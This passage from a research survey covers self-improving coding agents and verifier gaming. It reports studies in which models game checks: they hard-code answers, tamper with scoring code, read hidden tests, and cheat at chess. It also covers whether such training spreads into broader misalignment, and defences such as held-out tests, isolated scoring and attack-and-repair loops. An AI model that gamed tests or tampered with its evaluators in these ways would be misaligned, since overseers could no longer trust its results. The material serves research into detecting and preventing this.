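The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick B as the next parent, whereas a search guided by individual scores would pick A. It chooses parents by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the plausible success rates for each agent's clade and picks the agent with the highest draw. Clades with few results have a wide range of plausible rates, so their agents can still be picked. The system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test an existing one on another task, so an agent that fails its first few tasks doesn't use up a full evaluation.

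The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant to avoid circularity. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's advantage over the other two systems is much smaller on SWE-bench (0.51 compared with 0.44 and 0.41) but larger on Polyglot.

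In a comparison on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, all three systems started from an agent that solved 40 percent and were allowed 800 test attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50.0 percent, though the last ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts. Each system solved only two more tasks than the next, so the ranking is uncertain. The saving in processor time is clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and part of this saving comes from running many steps at once.

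A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks gave stronger evidence of improvement. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the success rate rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent. A leading human-designed agent scored 39.6 percent with the same language model.

The name refers to a theorem that a system which knew the exact clade-metaproductivity of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that:

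- only the utility of the final agent counts;
- utility is performance on repeatable tests, whose expected results do not depend on timing or earlier events;
- searching for proofs uses none of the budget;
- each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

The third assumption ignores the computation that makes real Gödel machines impractical. The theorem also does not establish how good the estimate is, and it equates utility with the test score. A clade whose members all exploited the same gap in the tests would therefore have high clade-metaproductivity.

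Some newer systems also let part of the verifier evolve. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent evaluates the coding agent's work before the full benchmark runs, and both agents evolve together. This gives the search earlier feedback, but some of its evidence comes from a reviewer that the loop has changed.

### A lifetime limit on false accepts

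All these systems rely on noisy scores, and the longer they run, the more likely they are to accept a change that only appears to help. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, which tries to limit the chance of ever accepting such a change. SEA keeps the language model fixed. It can change only the software around the model, such as its prompts, tools and step limits, and a small component that chooses strategy instructions.

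An ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent error rate assumes that the number of tasks is fixed in advance. If a loop checks the result after every task and stops as soon as the new version looks better, the error rate can rise far above 5 percent. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate no matter how often the loop checks or when it stops.

One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets on each task that the new version will do better. The odds are set so that, if the new version is no better, the tester cannot expect to profit, and the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore evidence, at the 5 percent level, that the new version is better.

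To judge a change to its software, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the improvement and subtracts a correction for how much the change shifts the results. SEA accepts the change if the remainder is above a small negative tolerance, and otherwise keeps the old version.

A 5 percent error rate for each decision would still let through about five of every hundred useless changes. SEA instead has a single error budget, *δ*₀, for its whole lifetime. It divides this among its tests, following an earlier design called the Statistical Gödel Machine. Test number *k* gets

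*δ*ₖ = *δ*₀ / (*Z* *k* log²(*k* + 1))

where *Z* is a constant that makes all the shares add up to *δ*₀, however many tests there are. With a lifetime budget of 5 percent, the first test gets about 3.1 percent, the second 0.6 percent and the tenth 0.026 percent. In the betting version, the tester would have to turn $1 into about $33 on the first test and about $3,900 on the tenth. The gate therefore becomes very strict, and Sengupta acknowledges that it may go on rejecting changes indefinitely.

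SEA records each decision and the share of the budget it used in a certificate. The certificate leaves several things open:

- **Whether the limit holds in a self-changing loop.** The statistical results behind it assume that the data do not depend on the system under test. SEA proposes its own changes, and each change affects the later data. The correction is meant to allow for this, but it requires knowing how strongly changes affect the data. Sengupta describes the safety of the combined method as an open question.
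- **Small losses.** The tolerance allows changes that make the system slightly worse. SEA compares each version only with the one before it, so these losses could add up, as in Moser and colleagues' example.
- **The intended goal.** The test compares rewards, so a change that exploits a gap in the reward can pass it.

SEA's published results don't test this gate either, because Sengupta left it out of the SWE-bench runs to save time. With SEA's other mechanisms, one strong model solved 28 of 52 tasks instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. Each figure comes from a single run.

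### Training the proposer on accepted programs

The language models in these systems keep the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but a loop can also train its model on the gate's results. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used an evolution loop to produce the training material. The loop builds on OpenEvolve and writes fast programs for graphics processors. The researchers collected 59,000 PyTorch modules from public code and had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, improve such modules within the loop. They trained their own models to imitate the steps that produced correct, faster programs, then concentrated reinforcement learning on the steps with the largest gains. They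 wanted a model that makes good single improvements inside the loop, rather than one that writes a perfect program at the first attempt.

The largest trained model had the best average speed-up on KernelBench in the study's comparison, ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Outside the benchmark, the developers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two widely used programs for running language models, accepted code from the system.

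Choosing the steps with the largest measured gains also favours steps whose gains are overestimated because of measurement error, and here such errors would affect the model as well as the archive. Du and colleagues reduced random variation in running times to within 1 percent by repeating measurements and removing outliers. They also checked that each program ran its own code instead of calling PyTorch. When they inspected programs by hand, they still found that strong commercial models sometimes passed by rewriting trivial operations, such as simple additions, with little practical benefit.

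### Why a learned tendency is harder to remove

People can delete a flawed program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they can also find and delete its descendants, because the archive records each agent's parent. When a loop instead uses the verifier's verdicts to train a model, the influence of many verdicts is spread across all of the model's weights, so there is no single faulty part to delete. The model may also apply what it has learned to new tasks with different verifiers.

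*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a tendency with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and marks each one as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the answer assigns the right direction to every train in the puzzle, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes.

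The researchers caught these answers by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. They gave 1,000 puzzles to each model:

| Model | Answers that passed only with the original names |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
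| Olmo 3 32B | 0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, with longer reinforcement learning | 13 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 |

Helff and colleagues describe these shortcuts as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. All the models that used the shortcuts probably had such training, but two Olmo 3 models that also had it never used them. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and the models they compared differ in many other ways.

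Their training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and the other with the renaming check. In the first copy, the rewards under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward from the usual verifier kept rising while the reward under the renaming check levelled off. By the end, the two rewards were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the verifier, but the experiment covered just one small model and one kind of puzzle.

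### What a model learns before it games the tests

A model can also learn about a check's weaknesses before it starts to exploit them. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) call this ability PRIME in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models on competitive programming problems using an incomplete set of tests, with three known gaps that let a program pass without solving the problem. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to identify the correct programs.

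At regular points during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and how a wrong program might pass. Two other language models graded the answers. In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the abilities appeared in this order:

| Training step | What the model had begun to do |
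|---|---|
| 27 | Judge whether a program is correct |
| 47 | Predict whether the incomplete tests will accept it |
| 103 | Explain how a wrong program could pass |
| 164 | Regularly submit wrong programs that pass |

"Regularly" means in at least a quarter of submissions in two consecutive evaluations. The model's pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and fell to 12 percent by the end of training, when it was passing the incomplete tests 86 percent of the time.

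Together, these three abilities predicted how often a model would later game the tests. Any good programmer needs the first, so it is not a sign of gaming, and the second and third can also help a model avoid fragile solutions. Beigi and colleagues found that models that were gaming the tests in fewer than 5 percent of submissions, but scored high on all three abilities, had an average gaming rate of 37 percent after 20 more steps. Models that scored low on the abilities averaged only 25 percent, even though they were already gaming in 15 to 30 percent of submissions.

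The researchers then changed the tests at step 180, when the model was gaming them in about 40 percent of submissions. When they closed two of the three gaps, the model exploited the third. When they switched to the complete tests, gaming fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the model could still explain the gaps in the incomplete tests about as well as before. After 80 steps with the complete tests, the researchers brought back the incomplete ones, and gaming returned to 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

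Fixing the verifier therefore stopped the behaviour without removing the ability behind it. The comparison between 22 and 164 steps may overstate the role of that ability, because the model had also had far more training by then and may have learned faster for other reasons. In another test, removing patterns in the model's internal activity that matched the three abilities lowered the gaming rate by 26 percentage points, which suggests that the ability does contribute. General coding accuracy fell only from 61 to 59 percent, but more of the submitted programs simply failed.

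### How far the tendency carries

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with exploitable checks. Both models learned to game the checks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so.

The models' tendency to game tests partly carried over to tasks they had not trained on. They tried to game new coding tests more often than before training, and they cheated in a chess test against the program Stockfish. But they missed some opportunities to cheat that the researchers considered obvious, and they typically stopped after trying their first idea. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to maximise reward.

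A more serious worry is that a model trained to game tests will also behave badly when there is no test to game, for example by deceiving or sabotaging the people it works for. Results on this disagree. The first four rows below follow Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of earlier work:

| Study | Training | Bad behaviour beyond gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, 2025 | Imitating examples of insecure code | Broad |
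| Taylor and colleagues, 2025 | Imitating examples of gaming, many outside coding | In some models |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Reinforcement learning on its own coding tasks, after training on documents about the exploits | Strong and consistent |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | A similar method, with open models and three exploits | Inconsistent, with rates of about 4 to 12 percent at best |
| Beigi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with three known gaps | Rose along with the PRIME score |
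| Yudelson and Ivanov | Reinforcement learning with many different gaps | Almost none |

The last two studies both used Betley and colleagues' questions, which are unrelated to coding tests, and got opposite results. Beigi and colleagues found that a model's PRIME score explained 77 percent of the variation in its rate of misaligned answers across points in a training process. Both figures rose during that process, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other, although the PRIME score rose about 45 steps earlier. Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no misaligned answers. They also told GPT-OSS during training that gaming the tests was unacceptable, to see whether breaking an explicit rule would make it behave worse in other ways. It kept gaming the tests but showed no increase in bad behaviour elsewhere.

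Several differences could explain the disagreement. Beigi and colleagues' main model belongs to the Qwen family, which was among the most strongly affected in Betley and colleagues' original study. Their training also rewarded the same three exploits repeatedly. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model trained this way may come to cheat generally, while one that meets many different gaps learns separate tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov also left out the documents about exploits that Anthropic had used, which may have taught Anthropic's models to connect gaming with a malicious character. Their two models were not immune, since both became broadly misaligned when trained on examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov caution that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a stronger effect.

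## Making the gate harder to exploit

Beigi and colleagues nearly eliminated gaming by switching to a complete set of tests. Most loops have no such set, so the people running them have to fix specific gaps in their checks, and a fix for one kind of gap often doesn't help with another.

| How a bad program gets through | Main defence | What the defence misses |
|---|---|---|
| No check covers a requirement | Output invariants and enforced limits on edits | Requirements that nobody thought to state |
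| The program changes the scoring or reads the answers | Scoring in a separate environment | Bad outputs that a weak check accepts |
| The program suits only the tests | Held-out checks | Flaws that the held-out check also overlooks |

### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud recommends five general precautions to AlphaEvolve users. Each would have stopped some of the failures described earlier and missed others:

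| Precaution | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reject programs that use forbidden operations, such as access to the operating system | Programs that reach outside their task | Faulty programs made of ordinary code, such as CacheCraft's winners |
| Confirm that code outside the editable block has not changed | Edits like the one that broke CacheCraft's long run | Harmful edits inside the block |
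| Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs | Programs that rely on random output | Programs that are wrong in the same way every time |
| Look for implausibly short running times | Programs that return stored answers at once | Stored answers in a program that also does slow work |
| Keep the scoring code in a file the language model cannot see | Programs written around details of that code | Anything the model can work out from its scores |

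Hiding the scoring code from the model also doesn't stop a candidate from changing that code if the two run together.

Google Cloud also warns about scores that add up several measures, because the search may raise one and neglect the rest. It suggests lowering the weight of the exploited measure, which may take two or three trial runs. Under the Self-Improving Coding Agent's formula, an agent that gives up immediately scores nearly 0.50. Weights of 0.8 for success and 0.1 each for cost and time would lower this to about 0.20. A gate that required a minimum success rate would reject that agent.

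If the search ignores a constraint, Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, a statement in the prompt that programs violating the constraint are invalid whatever their score. This statement may influence the proposer, but it doesn't change the gate. In Gallego's polynomial task, the winning program complied with the wording of a similar rule but still neglected the untested cases. If a constraint must hold, rejecting programs that violate it is safer than either measure.

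Fixed random seeds give every candidate the same conditions, but they also let the search fit programs to those particular seeds. A loop can avoid this by drawing a new seed each round, keeping it from the proposer, and running both the incumbent and the challenger on it. This requires one extra evaluation of the incumbent per round.

### Checks that pass when there is nothing to check

An output invariant protects the gate only if a missing output counts as a failure. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a check *vacuous* if it passes when the thing it examines is absent. In 57 agent loops from their own catalogue, they found 47 vacuous gates, all in code that had shipped and passed review. One gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to law reports on its reference list, so it never examined invented cases attributed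 to other reports.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score came from a similar fault. The verifier checked markers that the agent wrote, so it found no problems once an agent stopped writing them. Requiring a marker for every real tool call would have exposed the change.

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish this from *self-attestation*, in which the program under test supplies the value that the check relies on. Requiring the value to exist doesn't help, because the program can supply it. The verifier has to get the value from a source the program cannot change.

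### Keeping the scoring out of reach

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how much such separation achieves. AI agents tried to improve machine-learning models in a folder that also contained the scoring code and the held-out data. Scripted attacks tried to change the scoring code or to read the held-out data during training:

| Defence | Changing the scoring code | Reading held-out data |
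|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Score with a clean copy of the code, kept elsewhere | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Deny access to held-out data during training | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

In ordinary runs, where nobody told the agents to cheat, they tampered with the scoring in half of the episodes but never read the held-out data. Scoring with a clean copy kept the tampering from affecting any result. The one-half rate is weak evidence about agents in general, because both language models were weak by current standards and only two agent designs were tested. Each design ran half of the episodes, so one of them may account for all the tampering.

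A clean copy of the scoring code does not help if the agent can find the answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a bug-fixing task that left both the official fix and the hidden tests readable in the agent's environment. The agent submitted the official fix, so its success was not evidence that it could repair the bug. The paper recommends running hidden tests in a separate environment. *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents evolve programs together, does this by keeping its scoring code in a private folder and giving the agents only their scores.

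*ImpossibleBench* (2025) examined the effect of hiding the visible tests as well. It uses tests that contradict the task description, so any program that passes them must have cheated. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from changing the tests, but they could still write special cases for them.

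In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the separation for tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a computer terminal. Their system runs the verifier in a fresh environment and copies in only the files that the task should produce. This protects the verifier's code from tampering but doesn't strengthen its checks. On 102 tasks, it cut the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 70 to 30 percent, but only from 99 to 96 percent when Opus could read the verifier's code.

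### Where held-out checks keep their value

A held-out check works only if the proposer cannot infer what is in it. Leaving the details out of the task description is not always enough. For example, GPT-5.5 covered a hidden hash length that is common in published standards.

Gallego therefore recommends holding out properties that a model cannot look up or list, such as an unusual distribution of input data. Less obvious problem sizes can also work. Two hidden grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed programs with special code for the tested powers of two. If the hidden sizes had also been powers of two, those programs might have run their special code and gone undetected.

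The held-out check should also measure the quantity the search optimizes. Of the 16 programs whose gains disappeared in Gallego's audit, 14 still gave correct answers. A hidden test of correctness alone would have passed all 14, including eight that were tuned to the tested configurations and ran slower than the starting program on the hidden configuration.

Reading the code is an easier first step. Gallego found that a simple text search for conditions comparing settings with particular values flagged every program that used them to favour the tests. The search could not flag the multiplication program that ran out of fast memory, or the one with a slightly wrong constant.

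Frequent use weakens a held-out check. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that promotes an edit only if it passes the ordinary tests and scores at least as well as the current version on a held-out set. In the reported runs, the required margin was zero, so an edit with no real effect could pass about half the time by chance. Each check also reveals some information about the held-out set, so by Gallego's bound, a loop that checks more often needs more test cases to keep the same guarantee. A loop that uses held-out data in every round needs a separate set to evaluate its final winner.

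### Hidden tests or a judge

Held-out tests helped much less in *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). The researchers gave three commercial coding agents 154 contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held out 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, and manually reviewed the 27 solutions that looked suspicious.

Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven gamed the tests, three were partial solutions that relied on guesses or shortcuts, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones.

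GPT-5 did better as a judge. It read each problem and the final program, and on problems with sound tests it missed no known case and wrongly flagged one. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases, and people reviewed few of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so the judge may have missed some.

This doesn't contradict Gallego's advice, because the two studies addressed different questions. Gabor and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent had tried to solve the problem, which the code usually shows. Gallego wanted to know whether a gain in speed would carry over, which can depend on how a processor handles code that looks harmless. EvilGenie's hidden tests were a random sample of the original tests and shared their weaknesses, while Gallego chose configurations that differed from the tested ones. EvilGenie's agents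 also had only ten minutes per problem, and there was no search that kept the best of many programs.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this distinction more directly. In one task, success depended on the behaviour of simulated users, which the judge had no access to. Although the judge had the full text, each change and its own earlier verdicts, 44 percent of the changes it accepted made the real result worse. It also rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. In another task, where the text itself showed whether the agent had succeeded, the judge accepted no bad changes. This small pilot study covered only one agent, but it supports using a judge only to check what is shown in the information it receives.

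Contest programs may be unusually easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that the judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on the larger programs in SWE-bench than on contest problems.

### Making a review binding

A judge's objection protects the loop only if the gate acts on it. In the workshop study of self-critique, the model's warnings went into later prompts while the gate stayed the same, and the results were mixed.

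Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, compared advisory and binding reviews. Their system lets a coding agent move to the next stage only with fresh evidence about the current version of the code. They counted the cases in which a loop produced work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones:

| Type of loop | Cases out of 1,800 |
|---|---|
| No enforced review | 31 |
| Review that only gives advice | 14 |
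| Review that can block progress | 2 |

According to Proof-or-Stop's own project page, the binding review used almost the same number of tokens as the advisory one, so extra computing is unlikely to explain the difference between 14 and 2.

The drop from 31 to 2 is large in relative terms, but the failure rate was already under 2 percent, so it fell by only 1.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5). The 1,800 runs came from just 24 tasks and one family of models, so the result may not carry over to loops with harder tasks or weaker tests.

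### Attacking the verifier on purpose

People can also look for gaps in a check before a search finds them. In the audit of 1,968 terminal tasks described earlier, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, 2026) told three leading models to pass each check without doing the task. A language-model judge classified 75 percent of the 4,848 passing attempts as gaming. The researchers checked 49 of the affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

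Many tasks had several unrelated gaps, so closing one left the others open. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a loop that repeats these steps:

1. **Attack.** A language model, the hacker, gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. **Repair.** A second agent, the fixer, studies the successful attack and changes the verifier to reject it.
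3. **Confirm.** A third agent, the solver, attempts the task honestly. If its solution passes, the loop keeps the repair. Otherwise, it discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weaker model find gaps that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. Tasks that use the same testing code share repairs. Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired verifiers without seeing their code. For some of these attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a description of a publicly reported exploit.

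| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks with a published exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Successful attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98%, after a further correction | 76% | 65% |

All the KernelBench tasks in the study share one verifier, so repairs from many tasks could accumulate in it, and its final version contained defences that fixers had written for 13 tasks. The 77 Terminal-Bench tasks have less in common. In addition, the published Terminal-Bench exploits came from people, and Zhong and colleagues say that some depend on creative steps that current agents miss.

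### The repair that blocked honest programs

The KernelBench result needed a correction because the loop's final verifier rejected every honest solution in the test. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. This solution never used PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code, although the task instructions demonstrate it. When a repair blocked that method along with the attacks, the reference solution still passed, so the loop kept the repair.

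In one round, a fixer happened to test the standard method, noticed the problem and narrowed the repair, but later rounds copied the broad version back from other tasks.

After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer an honest program that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks, which raised the acceptance of honest solutions to 98 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and none of the test attacks succeeded again. However, relaxing the same checks in the verifier from round 5 raised the success rate of attacks with published exploits from 5 percent to 41 percent. The checks were a broad repair that covered gaps until later rounds closed them properly.

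On Terminal-Bench, every round included a language-model solver, yet the acceptance rate of honest solutions still fell by 11 percentage points. For a task about debugging a logistic regression, a fixer added a test that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The test stopped programs that faked success, but it also rejected solutions that used regularization, a standard technique that changes the calculation.

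Zeng and colleagues' newer version adds checks to protect honest solutions. A reviewer looks for repairs that change the meaning of the task, the loop replays known honest solutions, and a solver attempts the task without seeing the reference. On the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, the repairs reduced Opus 5's rate of successful exploits from 30 percent after separation to 12 percent. Its honest attempts passed 91 percent of the time, down from 93 percent before any changes. The smaller loss of honest passes is encouraging, but the newer study used other models and selected tasks with known honest solutions.

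Repeated repair also worked better than fixing everything at once. Zeng and colleagues tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then making a single repair. The table shows how Opus 5 did when it could read the verifier's code:

| Repair method | Successful attacks | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One repair, with checks to protect honest solutions | 83% | 94% |
| One repair, without those checks | 73% | 83% |
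| Repeated attack and repair | 63% | 91% |

Even with the best method, Opus gamed the tests in nearly two-thirds of attempts when it knew the code, compared with 12 percent when it did not. Much of the protection therefore depends on keeping the code secret.

The number of exploitable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues report an audit that found gaps in 47 of the 89 tasks, while Zhong and colleagues report 13. Both papers give the same total of 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference may come from how they counted tasks.

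### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

*Mutation analysis* is a way to find weak tests without an attacker. A tool makes small changes to a program, called mutants, and checks how many of them the tests detect. Here are four mutants of the correct bubble sort, tested on the three original lists:

| Change to the program | Do the tests detect it? |
|---|---|
| Reverse the comparison | Yes |
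| Delete the swap | Yes |
| Delete the outer loop, leaving a single pass | No |
| Swap equal numbers too | No |

The single-pass mutant is the broken program that the loop accepted in round 3. Mutation analysis would have revealed the gap in the tests before the search began, and someone could have added [3, 2, 1] to them. No test of the output can detect the last mutant, because swapping equal numbers doesn't change the output. Because of such *equivalent mutants*, even an excellent set of tests may not detect every change.

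*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) builds this method into a system that writes Java programs. A language model writes a program and tests for it, and a standard tool creates mutants. The model then uses information about which mutants survived to improve the tests. This repeats until no mutants survive or the system reaches its limit (five attempts in the experiments).

With GPT-4o mini, the whole system solved 80.9 percent of 164 problems, up from 71.7 percent. Most of the gain came from fixing compilation errors and using the example tests supplied with the problems. Generated tests and mutation analysis together added about 1.3 percentage points. Ravi and colleagues did not measure how much mutation analysis improved the tests.

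LLMLOOP's design would also be risky as a gate because, when a generated test fails, the model may change the program, the test or both until the test passes. The program and test can then share the same mistake, and mutation analysis makes the tests better at rejecting programs that don't share it. Starting from a trusted program, or having someone independently confirm the expected answers, avoids this problem.

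Other studies do measure test quality. In one example from *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), two rounds of feedback raised the share of detected mutants from 53 to 100 percent, while four rounds of ordinary prompting left it at 53. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write tests that detect mutants no earlier test had caught. Its tests detected 28.5 percent more mutants than those from the comparison method, with 19.3 percent fewer tests, and were slightly better at picking correct programs from ten candidates.

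Language models can write subtler mutants than simple rules can. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes eight plausible but wrong versions of one bug fix. A test that checked only whether the reported error was gone would have caught at most one of them.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) had models write faulty programs that would pass a given set of tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 98.2 percent of problems when it could see the tests and retry. Without seeing them, it succeeded on 12.2 percent at the first attempt, but on 83.5 percent when it could retry up to twice with details of each failure. Detailed feedback can therefore reveal a lot about hidden tests in a few rounds. Each faulty program that passes also points to a missing test that could be added to the gate.

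### What a stricter gate costs

Every additional check can reject good programs. If five checks each wrongly reject 3 percent of good candidates, and their errors are independent, the gate rejects about 14 percent of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a language-model judge to a fixed check cannot increase false accepts if a candidate must pass both, but it can increase false rejects. SEA's statistical gate involves a similar tradeoff, since it may reject useful changes indefinitely. In an evolution loop, rejecting a good program can also mean losing any later programs the search might have built on it.

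Running time and computing expenses vary widely. In Atinafu and Cohen's ordinary runs, scoring with a clean copy increased the median running time by 25 to 31 percent. Zhong and colleagues spent an estimated $5,000 on model calls for all their experiments, and the main KernelBench runs also occupied eight high-end processors for about 48 hours. That much computing is easier to justify for a verifier that many tasks share than for one that a team will use once. Ravi and colleagues report that their loops often take several minutes, even though the problems are small. A formal proof can replace many tests, but someone still has to check that its specification covers the task.

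Automatic checks can reduce human review. Gabor and colleagues had to read only 27 of 462 solutions closely. But someone still has to examine the checks. On KernelBench, the final verifier would have looked perfect if the researchers had measured only the attack success rate. They also tested it on honest programs and found that it rejected some.

A gate's resistance to unforeseen attacks is harder to estimate. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates until the gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged outputs. By the usual calculation, this would put the false-accept rate below 1.8 percent. They then damaged the outputs in new ways, and the unchanged gates accepted 23.3 percent. The repairs had fitted the gates to the first set of faults, just as a search fits programs to its tests, so a fair estimate needs faults that were not used in the repairs.

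For some tasks, the verifier cannot get the evidence it needs. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no change to the verifier's code would let it distinguish the two. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different test environment.
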